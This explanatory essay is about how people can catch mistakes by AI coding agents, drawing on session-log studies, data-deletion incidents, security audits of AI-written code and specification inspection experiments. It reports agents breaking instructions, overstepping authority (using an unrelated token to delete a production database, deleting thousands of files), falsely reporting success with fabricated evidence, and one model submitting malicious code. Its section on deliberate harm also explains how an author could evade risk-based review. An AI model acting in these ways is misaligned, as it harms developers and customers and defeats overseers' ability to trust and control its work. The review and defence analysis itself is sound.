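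A list of faulty lines does not show why the agent wrote them. *Failure as a Process* (2026) analyses 1,184 failed runs by command-line agents and looks for the decisive error in each. It attributes 57.9% to how the agent handled information and 32.8% to a lack of skill. The most common cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, meaning that the agent acted on an unchecked assumption about the task or its surroundings.

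This finding is consistent with the large share of implementation errors in RoadmapBench, because RoadmapBench classifies what went wrong in the code, while this finding concerns why it went wrong. The faulty behaviour in Lutz's spacecraft errors differed from the misunderstandings behind it in the same way. If the shop's agent wrongly assumes that the payment service takes cents, it writes a line in the order service that multiplies the amount by 100, which looks reasonable to a reviewer who reads only the diff. The agent's record of its work might show that it never opened the payment service's code to check.

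## Session logs and incident reports from AI agents

A session log holds the developer's requests and objections, the agent's replies and the commands the agent ran. It can therefore show commands that never appear in a diff and mistakes that the developer corrected before submitting anything. It also contains code that was discarded before the final commits, which studies of pull requests miss. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, cite an analysis of 6,000 command-line sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into the final commits.

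### What developers objected to

Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions, dated September 2024 to April 2026, from 1,639 code repositories. Developers saved most of the sessions to public GitHub projects with a logging tool called SpecStory. The rest came from users of Entire who agreed to make their logs public.

A mistake counts in the study only if the developer objected to it in the conversation. A language model, GPT-5.4, read each full session and proposed 29,896 episodes, each supported by quotations. A second pass discarded almost half, leaving 16,118. Many were discarded because the developer had not complained, or because the agent could have taken a supposedly skipped step outside the log. Two people checked 200 of the remaining episodes and judged 93% to be genuine. Two people also searched 30 sessions for missed episodes and gave an average score of 1.77 out of 2 for completeness.

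An episode could have more than one form, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

| Form | Share of episodes | A similar mistake in the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Broken constraint | 38.33% | The agent edits the payment service after the developer told it not to |
| Misread intent | 26.95% | The developer wants money returned, and the agent builds store credit |
| False report | 22.58% | The agent reports that partial refunds work, and the first one fails |
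| Faulty implementation | 17.82% | The comparison that should refuse large refunds is reversed |
| Wrong diagnosis | 11.56% | The agent blames the bank for amounts that are wrong because of the cents error |
| Overreach | 10.20% | The developer asks why a refund failed, and the agent rewrites the order service |
| Faulty command | 2.87% | The agent checks its work against the wrong database |

These forms do not correspond to levels of abstraction. The broken constraints alone include ignoring a request to stop asking for confirmation, expanding a change to one database column into a full migration, and running destructive commands on cloud infrastructure. A reviewer reading the diff would see the migration but not the other two.

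The causes are a better guide to where attention might help. An ambiguous or incomplete instruction contributed to 15.36% of all episodes, and to 44.10% of those in which the agent misread the developer's intent. For example, one developer asked for pagination and got a page that kept loading items as the user scrolled, with no button for the next page. But in 36.49% of episodes the agent did not follow a clear instruction, so a more precise request would not have helped. Jain wants programs to enforce the specification, which works for a limit on refund amounts but is harder for an instruction to keep a script short. The percentages are rough because the model's labels for causes matched the human experts' only 72% of the time, and the model could not determine a cause in 26.85% of episodes.

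Between February 2025 and April 2026, developers objected less often per message they wrote. Faulty implementations, wrong diagnoses and overreach made up a smaller share of the episodes, while broken constraints and false reports made up a larger share. Tang and colleagues suggest that training may reward code that passes tests, while following a developer's rules and reporting honestly are harder to measure.

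The growing number of command-line sessions could explain part of the shift. Broken constraints were involved in 49.49% of episodes in these sessions, compared with 32.26% in code editors, and faulty implementations in 8.49%, compared with 22.89%. When Tang and colleagues analysed the two settings separately, the share of broken constraints still rose significantly in both. The rise in false reports was not significant in either, and the fall in faulty implementations was significant only in editors. Because objections became rarer overall, broken constraints may not have become more frequent even though their share grew.

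The small share of faulty code in command-line sessions may also have a less encouraging explanation. People tend to delegate larger tasks there, and someone who never opens the changed files can object when the agent breaks a rule but won't see a reversed comparison in the code. In editors, developers often fix small coding mistakes themselves without mentioning them, so the logs miss those too.

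False reports matter for review because a busy reviewer may read the agent's summary instead of its code. In one session, a developer asked the agent to verify, item by item, that a feature was complete and working. The agent reported that all ten tasks were done. The developer then tried it and got an error because the database lacked a column the feature needed.

### How much damage the mistakes did

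In 90.50% of episodes, the mistake only wasted effort or reduced trust. Another 8.44% caused damage that was easy to reverse, and 11 episodes (0.07%) caused damage that was hard to reverse.

| What the damage affected | Easy to reverse (1,361 episodes) | Hard to reverse (11 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Code or the task in progress | 76.34% | 9.09% (1) |
| Project state, such as the version history or a deployed site | 18.37% | 36.36% (4) |
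| Environment or configuration | 2.06% | 9.09% (1) |
| External state, such as data held by a cloud service | 3.23% | 45.45% (5) |

Nearly all the hard-to-reverse damage was outside the code. That makes sense, since a developer can usually restore an earlier version of a file but may have no copy of a customer's account. Most of these cases involved an agent exceeding its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation or by rewriting a project's history and deleting uncommitted work. But there were only eleven cases, so reclassifying one would move the percentages by nine points. Severity was also the model's least reliable label, matching the experts' judgement only 64% of the time.

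Faulty code caused a lot of ordinary damage. A quarter of the faulty implementations damaged something. That is roughly 720 episodes, or just over half of all episodes with any damage. The two columns of the table support opposite conclusions about how much code matters if they are read separately, with the right-hand column suggesting that it hardly matters.

The 90.50% doesn't show that most of the mistakes were minor, either, because a developer had caught every one in this sample. Where the log showed how an episode ended, the agent had corrected itself unprompted in only 2.99% of cases and after the developer objected in 91.49%. Tang and colleagues conclude that the low damage depends on developers watching closely, which they doubt will scale as agents take on longer tasks. The logs also can't reveal mistakes that nobody noticed. If the shop and the developer both forgot partial refunds,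 the session would look like a success.

### When a run goes wrong

Someone who can't watch a whole session might hope to watch just the part where it goes wrong. *Failure as a Process* compared 1,184 failed runs with 610 successful ones, and also recorded when the decisive error occurred in each failed run. The runs used three agent programs, each paired with seven models from 2025, on 89 command-line tasks.

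For each failed run, annotators marked the decisive error (median step 7), the point after which the agent never recovered (median step 12), and the first visible sign of trouble (median step 16). The median run length was 27 steps. In one run, the agent tried to enter a project's folder at step 2. The command failed without an error message, and the agent assumed it had worked. It built an entire website in the wrong folder and found out at step 23, when it tried to save the result to the project's history.

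A person who reviews the diff reads it long after the decisive error. Watching live is also hard, because in the median run only one step separated the decisive error from the point where recovery became impossible. Errors are a poor reason to interrupt, since 71% of the successful runs contained at least one that the agent corrected. Successful and failed runs produced visible error signals about equally often, but the agent reacted to at least one signal while recovery was still possible in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones.

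The same study tested whether another language model could monitor the agent. When this monitor judged that a run was already lost, it was right 82% of the time, but it almost never flagged a run while it could still be saved. It caught 18.2% of lost runs when given only the task's name and 28.8% when given the task's main requirements. The largest relative improvement was for errors in which the agent had ignored a requirement, where detection rose from 3% to 22%. A human observer would probably need the requirements as well. Writing down what the refund feature must do could therefore help someone supervise the session, even if they never compare the page with the finished code.

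These runs provide little evidence about harm. Each took place in an isolated environment, and automatic tests caught every failure, so a mistake at step 7 wasted only computing time. More worryingly, in 26% of failed runs, the agent claimed success and supported the claim with fabricated evidence, usually from the point of no return onwards.

### A deleted database and 48,000 deleted files

An early error does far more damage when the next command is irreversible. PocketOS makes software for running car rental businesses. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a separate setup for testing. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the agent found that its credentials did not match and decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at the company's cloud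 provider, Railway. It searched the code, found an access token in a file unrelated to the task, and used it.

The founder, Jer Crane (lifeof_jer), writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that this one request deleted the live database and all its volume-level backups in nine seconds. Customers lost access to their reservations. VPN Central's *Claude-powered Cursor agent deleted PocketOS production database in 9 seconds* reports that Railway later recovered the data and fixed the outdated access point used for the deletion. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted, but it does suggest that unclear rules were not the main problem.

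An earlier review of the architecture might have prevented this incident. A reviewer who asked what the staging environment could reach might have noticed that a file the agent could read contained a token with the power to delete live data, and that a single request could destroy the backups along with the original. Restricting the token would have protected the database from every later session, whether or not anyone was watching. Reviewing the agent's code could not have prevented the incident, because the agent had not submitted any, and reviewing the task would not have helped, because the task was routine.

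The September case is closer to a coding error. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) describes a developer who was using Claude Code to repair software that analyses historical stock-option data. He told the agent to copy the files it needed, fix and test the copies, and leave the originals alone. Ten of eleven repair jobs went well. The last was to rebuild the test copy, which contained 614 Windows junctions. Junctions look like folders but point to other locations, in this case the live files.

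The agent cleaned up the old test copy first. It treated the junctions as ordinary folders, followed them, and deleted about 55,550 files in under two minutes. It was supposed to delete only about 7,300. The other 48,218 were live files, and it also deleted the stored versions in the project's Git history. The agent then told the developer to stop and read its message, because it had broken something. These details come from one developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*.

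The French site Developpez, in *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes*, attributes the deletion to a cleanup script that the agent wrote. That makes the mistake an implementation error rather than a specification error, because the developer had said to leave the originals alone. Someone who knew about the junctions could have found the mistake by reading the script before it ran, but a temporary script like this may never reach a pull request. A list of the files the script was about to delete would have exposed the problem even to someone who could not read code, and a backup on another machine would have let the developer restore the files.

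Other cases from 2026 involved similar one-line mistakes. Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI, in a statement reposted by Willison (2026), said that GPT-5.6 had deleted files in a handful of cases, most often when users gave it full access without a sandbox. The model tried to change the home folder setting to a temporary folder, and deleted the user's real home folder by mistake. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) describes asking Claude Code to remove one outdated working copy of a project. He could have prevented the loss of all 29 copies he was using, and their uncommitted changes, by reading a single command, but he approved the suggested cleanup without checking it.

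One remedy is to let people review an agent's actions the way they review its code. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) presents YoloFS, a file system that holds an agent's changes in a staging area until the user accepts them and lets the agent return to an earlier snapshot. The agent corrected its own mistakes in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden side effects, and the effects in all 11 remained open to review. On 112 routine tasks, users had to step in less often than with the ordinary setup, and the agent succeeded just as often.

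A system like this would have shown the stock-options developer a list of tens of thousands of deletions outside the test copy, which the developer could have rejected in seconds. It would not have saved the PocketOS database, because a file system controls only local files and the agent deleted the database on Railway's servers.

### Outages and the code behind them

Amazon's online shop had several serious outages in early March 2026, including a six-hour one in which customers could not check out or see prices. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported that internal documents described a "trend of incidents" related to "Gen-AI assisted changes", among other factors. Amazon disputed this in a statement quoted in The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day ‘code safety reset’ after outages*, saying that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that the cause was a user error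 which Amazon's systems had allowed to spread too far. Wharton's *Governing AI Agents* reports that Amazon said an engineer had acted on inaccurate information, and that faulty AI-written code was not the root cause.

By Amazon's account, the only AI-related incident falls under agent actions and the decisions people base on them, and reading agent-written code would not have prevented it. The Financial Times reports that AI-assisted changes contributed to several outages, but doesn't describe the changes in enough detail to show whether the mistakes were in the requirements, the interfaces or individual lines of code. According to internal documents reported by Fortune (2026), Dave Treadwell, the senior vice-president in charge, told Amazon staff that safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established, and announced "controlled friction" for changes to the most critical parts of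 the shop.

An earlier Amazon outage looks more like the PocketOS case. In December 2025, engineers at Amazon's cloud division let the company's coding agent, Kiro, change a system that customers use. Kiro deleted the environment to recreate it, which interrupted the system for 13 hours. Amazon called this "user error, not AI error", but it could have been both, since a person may have granted too much access and the agent may have used it badly. Limiting what Kiro could delete would have prevented the deletion in either case.

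In one of the eleven hard-to-reverse episodes in the session logs, though, the damage came from what the agent wrote. A developer wanted customers to be able to log in without a password. The project used Terraform, a tool that changes a cloud setup to match files describing it. The agent said it was adding the new login method, but its edit to the files made Terraform replace the whole store of user accounts. The developer said the existing users' data was gone. The agent's next edit would have deleted the store again.

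The mistake was in the configuration, and the faulty lines appeared in the diff. To recognise them, a reviewer would have needed to know which settings Terraform can change in place and which force it to destroy and recreate a resource. The plan Terraform produces before making changes is much easier to check, because it lists what will be destroyed. The developer used such a plan to catch the second deletion.

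The blogger spikelab found that a commit by Claude had removed 876 files from version control and left only 7. The commit message sounded harmless, but a glance at the number of changed files in the diff would have been enough to catch the mistake. The files were still on disk, so the mistake did little harm.

Deletions probably dominate the public record because they are easy to trace and describe, whatever their share of the harm. When a database disappears nine seconds after an agent sends a request, the cause is obvious. If an agent writes a reversed comparison in March and customers exploit it in September, several people may have edited the file in between, and the company has little reason to publish who or what wrote the line. The security vendor Adversa AI counts nine public cases between June 2025 and July 2026 in which a coding agent destroyed data. That figure can't show which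 kind of mistake does more harm without the number of sessions in which agents could have destroyed data and a similar count for faulty code.

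## Security tests of AI-written code and the problem of deliberate harm

Most of the mistakes in session logs and incident reports were found because something broke or a developer objected. A security flaw can stay in working software for years without breaking anything, so researchers look for them by auditing code or attacking running applications. The choice of review level matters for two common kinds of flaw because finding each kind takes different knowledge.

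### A missing check and an unsafe query

Suppose the shop's refund service has two pages that require a login, one where customers look up a refund by its number and one where they search their refunds for a word. The lookup page fetches refund 1041 without checking that it belongs to the customer who asked, so anyone with an account can read a stranger's refunds by changing the number. The search page pastes the customer's text into a database query, so a customer who types some SQL, the query language, can change what the query does.

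The unsafe query is an SQL injection, a typical implementation bug. The missing check is a failure of authorisation (the rules on who may do what), which people usually call a design flaw. *ABSENTIA* (Duarte, Oke and colleagues, 2026) explains the difference with a similar pair of invoice pages. Injection is unsafe in every application, so a tool's developers can write one rule against it for a whole programming language. The same lookup page would be correct in an application whose users share their records. Whether it is a flaw depends on who owns a refund at this shop and whether other code already limits customers to their own refunds.

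However, "design flaw" is a loose label that can cover mistakes in either the specification or the implementation. If nobody decided who may see a refund, the mistake is in the specification. If the specification includes the rule but the agent applied it to nine pages and missed the tenth, it is an implementation mistake. The repair may be the same in both cases, such as adding one condition to a query.

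Someone reading the specification can notice that it omits who may see a refund, but cannot see the unsafe query. That query is visible in a single line of the diff, but a reviewer reading the diff has to know the shop's rule to object to the lookup. A tester can find the missing check without reading any code, by logging in as one customer and requesting another's refund. This test requires a running application, an account for each kind of user, and someone who knows what each user should be allowed to see.

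### What scanners and agents can find

Duarte and colleagues collected 30 published access-control vulnerabilities from 25 open-source web applications. CodeQL and Semgrep, two static analysis tools, found none of them, although Semgrep produced 6,398 warnings on the same code. These tools can check whether a page has a standard guard, such as a login requirement, but not whether that guard is the right one for the page's data.

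An AI agent that searched the code without direction found 3 of the 30. It used an average of 59 of the 200 turns allowed for each application, and usually stopped because it judged the search complete. Duarte and colleagues then had the same model list every route, meaning every address at which the application accepts requests. For each route in turn, the model worked out what the route should guarantee and looked for a request that would violate that guarantee. This procedure found 19 of the 30. Nearly all the improvement came from covering the routes one by one, which raised the count to 18 without the other steps.

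Scanners did better on injection, though not in every language. On a standard set of Java programs, CodeQL scored 0.49 on a scale where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and the directed agent scored 0.37. On the Python set, the agent scored 0.43 and CodeQL about 0.18. In the formula for harm prevented per hour, the share that automatic checks catch is therefore close to zero for missing authorisation if a team uses only ordinary scanners, and low to moderate for injection.

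People still need to review a directed agent's work, but they judge its reports instead of searching the code themselves. The median application had 151,000 lines, and the agent produced an average of 77 reports. A security reviewer checked a sample without knowing another model's verdicts and confirmed 42% of the access-control reports. The agent also missed 11 of the 30 vulnerabilities, including 8 where it had examined the right route. The applications were not chosen because AI wrote them, so the results measure how well tools detect such flaws, not how often coding agents create them.

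Another approach is for people to write the missing rule into the code as annotations. *Anota* (2025) describes a tool that uses such annotations to detect business-logic vulnerabilities, which break a rule specific to the application. The paper's list of common weaknesses includes earlier tools for SQL injection but none for missing authorisation.

### Flaws in AI-written applications

Two benchmarks give overall security failure rates for AI-written code. *BaxBench* (2025) tested models on writing 392 server programs and attacked the ones that worked. On average, the attacks succeeded against more than half of each model's working programs. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 186 feature requests from real projects in which a human programmer had once built the same feature insecurely. The agent with the most working solutions, SWE-agent running Claude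 4 Sonnet, produced a working feature in 57% of tasks and one that was also secure in 11.8%. Those tasks were selected for being easy to get wrong, and the models are now old. The overall rates also combine missing checks with unsafe handling of input. So do two figures cited in *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026): 45% of AI-written samples failed security tests in one study, and 12.1% of AI-attributed Python files on GitHub had a detectable weakness in another.

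For *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected 9,041 open-source applications in which Claude Code or Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, had written at least 90% of the code. They randomly selected 200 web applications from those that were online. AI auditors proposed vulnerabilities, and two of the researchers independently checked whether each could be exploited. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. The table shows four of their ten categories of vulnerability.

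| Category | Vulnerabilities | Rated critical or high | Applications affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken access control | 339 (28.6%) | 79% | 64% |
| Injection | 199 (16.8%) | 74% | 54% |
| Authentication failures (weak or missing proof of identity) | 176 (14.8%) | 71% | 51.5% |
| Insecure design | 62 (5.2%) | 39% | 25% |

In these applications, access-control flaws outnumbered injection flaws by 1.7 to 1, and 71 of them were critical, compared with 32 of the injection flaws. Scanners also miss more of the access-control flaws, so these probably make up an even larger share of the flaws left after automatic checks. But injection flaws affected more than half of the applications, so a team that stopped looking for them would be taking a serious risk.

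It is less clear whether business-logic flaws now outweigh the classic bugs. The audit's closest category is probably insecure design, which is small and contains no critical flaws. But an auditor can recognise a broken business rule only by knowing or guessing the rule. If a shop allows one refund per item and its code allows two, the code may look correct to an outsider. The audit therefore probably undercounts these flaws, and nobody has measured by how much.

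Deng and colleagues also traced where each vulnerability began, and their results can support opposite conclusions. They place 15% in the specification stage, mostly shortcuts taken to make a demonstration work, and 57% in the implementation stage. Nearly all of the implementation vulnerabilities (658) broke what they call hidden security rules, requirements that safe code must meet but the user's request did not mention. Counting unstated requirements as gaps in the specification would move those 658 to the specification stage and raise its share from 15% to 71%.

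Neither count is quite right. A competent programmer encrypts passwords without being told, so it seems odd to blame the shop's page of rules for leaving that out. But no programmer can work out from general knowledge whether the shop's support staff may see bank details. Rules like password encryption can go into standing instructions that apply to every task, but a person who knows the business has to supply rules like the one about bank details.

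In an experiment from the same study, standing security instructions more than halved the rate at which vulnerabilities returned. Deng and colleagues recreated the situations in which 70 of the vulnerabilities had arisen and asked agents to build the same features again, three times under each of eight conditions. With a short request to GPT-5.6-Terra, a mid-range 2026 model, the vulnerability returned in 25.7% of runs. The rate fell to 11.0% when the request also said the code should be ready for production, and to 11.9% when the agent had a set of security instructions. Using a stronger model made almost no difference, at 26.2%.

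A detailed request with technical instructions raised the rate to 45.7%. Deng and colleagues conclude from the agents' traces that the agents followed the detailed text more literally and used less of their own judgement. This complicates the argument that tight specifications reduce defects. A specification that describes the refund feature in detail but omits who may see a refund may be more dangerous than a vague one, so reviewers should check specifications for omissions as well as errors.

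Some of the worst flaws were easy to see in the code. In one application, the login code contained a note to add password verification later and let the user in for now. Deng and colleagues found 50 such vulnerabilities, in code that was marked as unfinished and never completed, and rated 90% of them critical or high. In about a fifth of the repeated-task runs that reproduced a vulnerability, the agent recognised the risk but delivered the insecure code anyway, often with a warning or comment. A reviewer can search for such comments in seconds and then read the few places where they appear.

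The sample consists of public projects with little human involvement, so the rates may not apply to a company that reviews its changes. It also includes no comparable applications written by people. The severity ratings estimate what an attacker could do and don't measure actual attacks.

A single access-control flaw can cause large and permanent harm, whoever wrote the code. Duarte and colleagues describe a flaw in OpenReview, a site that runs peer review for scientific conferences. In November 2025, the flaw exposed the identities of authors and reviewers for more than 10,000 submissions. People who obtained the data harassed reviewers and offered them bribes. The organisers restored the earlier scores and reassigned the senior reviewers, but they could not undo the loss of anonymity.

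### Whether reviewers notice planted vulnerabilities

Researchers have planted security flaws in code changes to measure how often developers find them in review. Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, gave 146 participants a change of about 140 lines to a program that manages employees' holidays. One group's version contained an SQL injection, which 52 of 80 reviewers found. The other group's version accepted a negative number that an employee could use to gain an unfair advantage, and only 14 of 66 reviewers found this flaw.

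Both flaws come from unchecked input, and neither takes expert knowledge to fix. Textbooks teach SQL injection, so reviewers recognise the pattern, but they had to imagine for themselves how someone might misuse a negative number. When the researchers said that the code contained a vulnerability and invited those who had missed it to look again, 13 more people found the injection and 7 more found the unchecked number. Even then, 45 of the 66 still missed the unchecked number. Eight participants mistook an ordinary bug, which the researchers had also planted, for the vulnerability.

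Reviewers were therefore best at finding flaws that a general rule can describe, which are also the flaws for which scanners are most useful. If the same holds for missing authorisation, ordinary line-by-line review and scanning miss much the same flaws, and adding more of one does little to catch what the other misses. The experiment did not include a missing ownership check, so this is an inference from one flaw that depended on how people might misuse the program.

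A sentence of instruction can help reviewers a great deal. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two flaws in 160 lines of code and divided 150 participants into four groups. The code wrote a user's email address and password to a log file when an error occurred, and it protected passwords with MD5, which attackers can break.

| Instructions | Found the password in the log | Found the broken method |
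|---|---|---|
| Review the change | 1 of 33 (3%) | 7 of 33 (21%) |
| Review it for security | 19 of 41 (46%) | 25 of 41 (61%) |

The other two groups also received a security checklist, but they did no better than the group with the instruction alone, even when every item was relevant to the change. The harm prevented per hour thus depends on what reviewers look for as well as on the level they read. The instruction probably has a drawback too, since nobody in the 2021 experiment who reread the code for vulnerabilities found the ordinary bug they had missed the first time.

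In everyday review, people seldom raise security. The 2021 paper cites a study by di Biase and colleagues in which about 1% of review comments on Chromium, the open-source browser behind Chrome, concerned possible security flaws. Yu, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *Security Defect Detection via Code Review*, found an even lower share, 614 of 432,585 comments, in four projects from OpenStack (software for running cloud services) and Qt (a toolkit for building windows and buttons). Of the 539 raised by reviewers, 210 concerned race conditions, 123 crashes, 31 improper access and none SQL injection. Yu and colleagues searched by keyword, so they will have missed comments that used other words, and SQL injection has few places to occur in Qt. A low share of comments might also mean that the code had few flaws, but that explanation is less convincing given that 32 of 33 reviewers with no special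 instructions said nothing about one of the planted flaws, a password in a log file.

People wrote the code in these experiments, or at least the reviewers had no reason to think otherwise. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software engineers as they reviewed code that was either labelled as AI-written or unlabelled, and found that the label affected how long they spent but not how closely they scrutinised the code. If engineers don't look at AI-written code any more critically, the older detection rates are a reasonable first guess for agents' changes of a similar size.

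### When the author intends harm

All the evidence so far concerns unintentional mistakes, which occur where the work is difficult or the author is careless. An author who wants to cause harm can choose where to put the flaw. If the shop announces that people review only specifications, such an author will write an excellent specification and reverse a comparison in the code. If people review only the code, the author can add a sentence to the specification that lets any support account approve refunds, and the code will correctly implement it.

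The author could be an employee, an outsider who has slipped instructions into something the agent reads, or the agent itself. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026), a model the institute was testing in July 2026 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project, where a human maintainer rejected it. The argument holds even if such behaviour is rare, as long as the author can learn or guess what reviewers read. An agent with access to a project's review rules and past comments could do that easily.

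Records of past failures cannot settle where reviewers should look for deliberate harm. If the records showed that 95% of past harm came from specifications, reviewers looking for honest mistakes would have good reason to spend nearly all their time there, but an author who intended harm would then have good reason to hide it in the code. Sorting by risk has the same problem. A score that sends the riskiest 500 lines to a person protects less against an author who knows how the score works and puts the harmful line among the other 4,500.

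Choosing at random whether to review the specification or the code keeps an author from knowing which one will go unread. Suppose a reviewer has a 30% chance of catching harm planted in the specification when reading it, and a 50% chance of catching harm planted in the code when reading that. A team that always reads only the specification has no chance of catching harm planted in the code. If it instead reads the code for a random three in eight changes and the specification for the rest, it has about a 19% chance of catching the harm in either place. Over ten attempts, the chance of catching at least one rises to about 87%.

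Those percentages are optimistic because they use the detection rates from the refund example, where the flaws were accidents. A careful author would make a flaw harder to see than a well-known broken method for protecting passwords. Reading all 5,000 lines in that example took 12.5 hours. Reading a random tenth takes 1.25 hours and gives a 5% chance of catching one planted line, or about a 64% chance of catching at least one over twenty such changes. But if the first attempt can empty the shop's bank account, catching a later one doesn't prevent the loss. The most dangerous operations therefore need limits that hold whether or not anyone reads the change, such as a cap on refunds that the agent has no permission to alter.

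Random reading is worth keeping at every level, because an author who intends harm is certain to succeed at a level that nobody reads. It should stay small, though, since deliberate harm may be so rare that time spent guarding against it would prevent more harm elsewhere. Random reading also helps with honest mistakes. Failure records and review comments show only what someone noticed, whereas a random sample of unread code lets a team estimate how many defects it is leaving there.

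The sample should include the tests, configuration and instruction files that steer an agent, as well as specifications and code. In one application that Deng and colleagues audited, an instruction file contained a direction to protect a secret key with a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, so that the key could be stored safely with the code. The agent followed the instruction and exposed the key. That looks like an honest misunderstanding, but someone who wanted the key could have written the same instruction, and a reviewer who trusted the file would have found that the code matched it.

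## Experiments and case studies on reviewing specifications and plans

In the refund example, an hour spent reviewing the specification prevents 5.4 units of harm, assuming the reviewer finds 30% of the errors that automatic checks miss and every correction reaches the working code. Controlled experiments from the 1990s give some idea of how many errors people find in specifications. The evidence on whether corrections reach code that nobody reads comes mostly from case studies.

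### The workflow and its weak points

Teams that review specifications instead of code follow roughly these steps, and each can fail.

| Step | How it can fail in the shop |
|---|---|
| A person approves the requirements and acceptance criteria | Nobody notices that partial refunds are missing |
| A person approves the plan | The person skims it and misses that both services will keep refund records |
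| The agent writes the code | The specification has the right limit on refunds, but the agent reverses the comparison |
| Tests, a proof or another agent compares the code with the specification | The tests run each service separately and miss the confusion of cents and euros |
| A person releases the change | The person trusts a test report that omits tests that never ran |

In *Bootstrapping Coding Agents*, Monperrus (2026) argues that if agents can rebuild the code at any time, reviewers should audit the specification, since a mistake there will recur in every version. He gave Claude Code a 926-word specification of a simple coding agent, which an engineer can read in under five minutes, and it wrote a working program. That program then implemented the same specification again, and manual checks confirmed that both versions met it.

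However, each rebuild can also reverse a comparison, so a team that frequently rebuilds its code needs tests it can reuse on every version. Monperrus also acknowledges that his specification was simple and that longer ones may contain contradictions. The specification for StrongDM's Attractor project has about 34,900 words, which would take around three hours to read at the same pace.

Agents do not reliably follow what people have approved. *A Gated Spec-Driven Workflow* (Abdo and Brom, 2026) cites the ANCHOR benchmark, which sets rules on things like which parts of a project to change and how to validate the work. The best system followed 70.1% of the individual rules, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every rule. An agent given a long and entirely correct specification may therefore still break part of it.

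Written limits can still be very effective. In a pilot by Qu and colleagues, also cited by Abdo and Brom, Claude Code running the model GLM-4.6 acted outside its task in 17.1% of runs when the request didn't state what was authorised and what was out of scope, and in none when the request ended with that statement. A reviewer who adds a few such lines to a specification could prevent harmful commands that would never appear in a diff.

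Some approvals do not come from a person. Abdo and Brom describe a fintech startup that required someone other than the author to review each change. In 71 of the 263 merges that followed, the only approval came from an agent using the technical lead's account. These approvals were for code, but an agent with the same access could approve a plan.

### How many errors people find in specifications

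*Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections* (Porter, Votta and Basili, 1995) reports an experiment with 48 graduate students, who worked in teams of three. Each team inspected a 24-page specification for a system that monitors water levels and a 31-page specification for a car's cruise control. The researchers knew of 42 faults in the first and 26 in the second, and had planted none of them. Reviewers read alone for up to two hours and then met for up to two more. Porter and Votta repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, and described it in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*.

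Some teams searched however they liked, and others used a checklist of general questions. In the remaining teams, each reviewer followed a procedure for finding one class of fault, such as missing functions or inconsistent data types.

| Reviewers | Share of known faults found with own methods or a checklist | Share found with specific procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 35% | 51% |
| Professionals | 21% | 38% |

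The 30% in the refund example falls within this range. Each team spent up to twelve person-hours on a document, or at most half an hour per page, so finding 30% of the errors in one page of rules in an hour seems plausible. The true shares are probably lower than those in the table, because the researchers could count only the faults they knew about. The professionals' 38% comes from just four inspections. The professionals may have found fewer faults than the students because most of each document was in a formal notation and the students were taking a course in formal methods.

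A checklist did not help, as in the later experiments on security review, but the procedures did, even though they addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. The meetings produced no net gain. In the professionals' meetings, teams found another 5.0% of the known faults but failed to record 6.7% that someone had already found alone. This suggests that the shop could ask one person to look for missing rules and another to check units and data types, then combine their notes without a meeting.

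Low detection rates also led Martin and Tsai to propose, in *N-Fold Inspection* (1990), that several teams inspect the same document independently. A single moderator then merges their reports, and the method relies on different teams finding different faults (Porter, Siy and Votta, *A Review of Software Inspections*, 1995). Martin and Tsai judged the method cost-effective after a pilot study. In *An experimental study of fault detection in user requirements documents* (1992), Schneider, Tsai and Martin gave nine teams a document with planted faults. Their experiment confirmed that formal inspection finds a small share of the faults in requirements documents and that using several teams helps.

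If each team finds 30% of the faults and the teams' misses are unrelated, three teams together will find about 66%. They would find fewer if some faults are hard for every team to find. Three teams also spend three times as many hours in total, so the number of faults found per hour falls by about a quarter even if their misses are unrelated.

Inspection can still be worth the time it takes. The 1995 review cites Doolan's calculation that each hour spent inspecting requirements at Shell Research saved an average of 30 hours of maintenance. That figure assumes every fault the inspectors found would otherwise have reached users, although testing would have caught some.

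None of these experiments shows how well reviewers notice that a document describes the wrong product. The document's authors did not attend the meetings in the experiments by Porter and his colleagues. A reviewer can find a missing function if another page refers to it, but nothing on the shop's page of rules refers to partial refunds.

### Why only the user can judge a specification

Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research uses "intent formalization" to mean turning what a user wants into specifications that a program can check. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from the list 1, 2, 3, 2, 4. One program might keep a single 2 and return 1, 2, 3, 4, while another might remove every number that appears more than once and return 1, 3, 4. A test with the expected result would settle which is right. A general rule could cover every possible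 list, and a program could check the rule each time the code runs or prove that it always holds.

Specifications are hard to review mainly because the user's intent exists only in the user's head, so only the user can say whether a specification is right. A developer can test code against a specification but has nothing independent to test the specification against.

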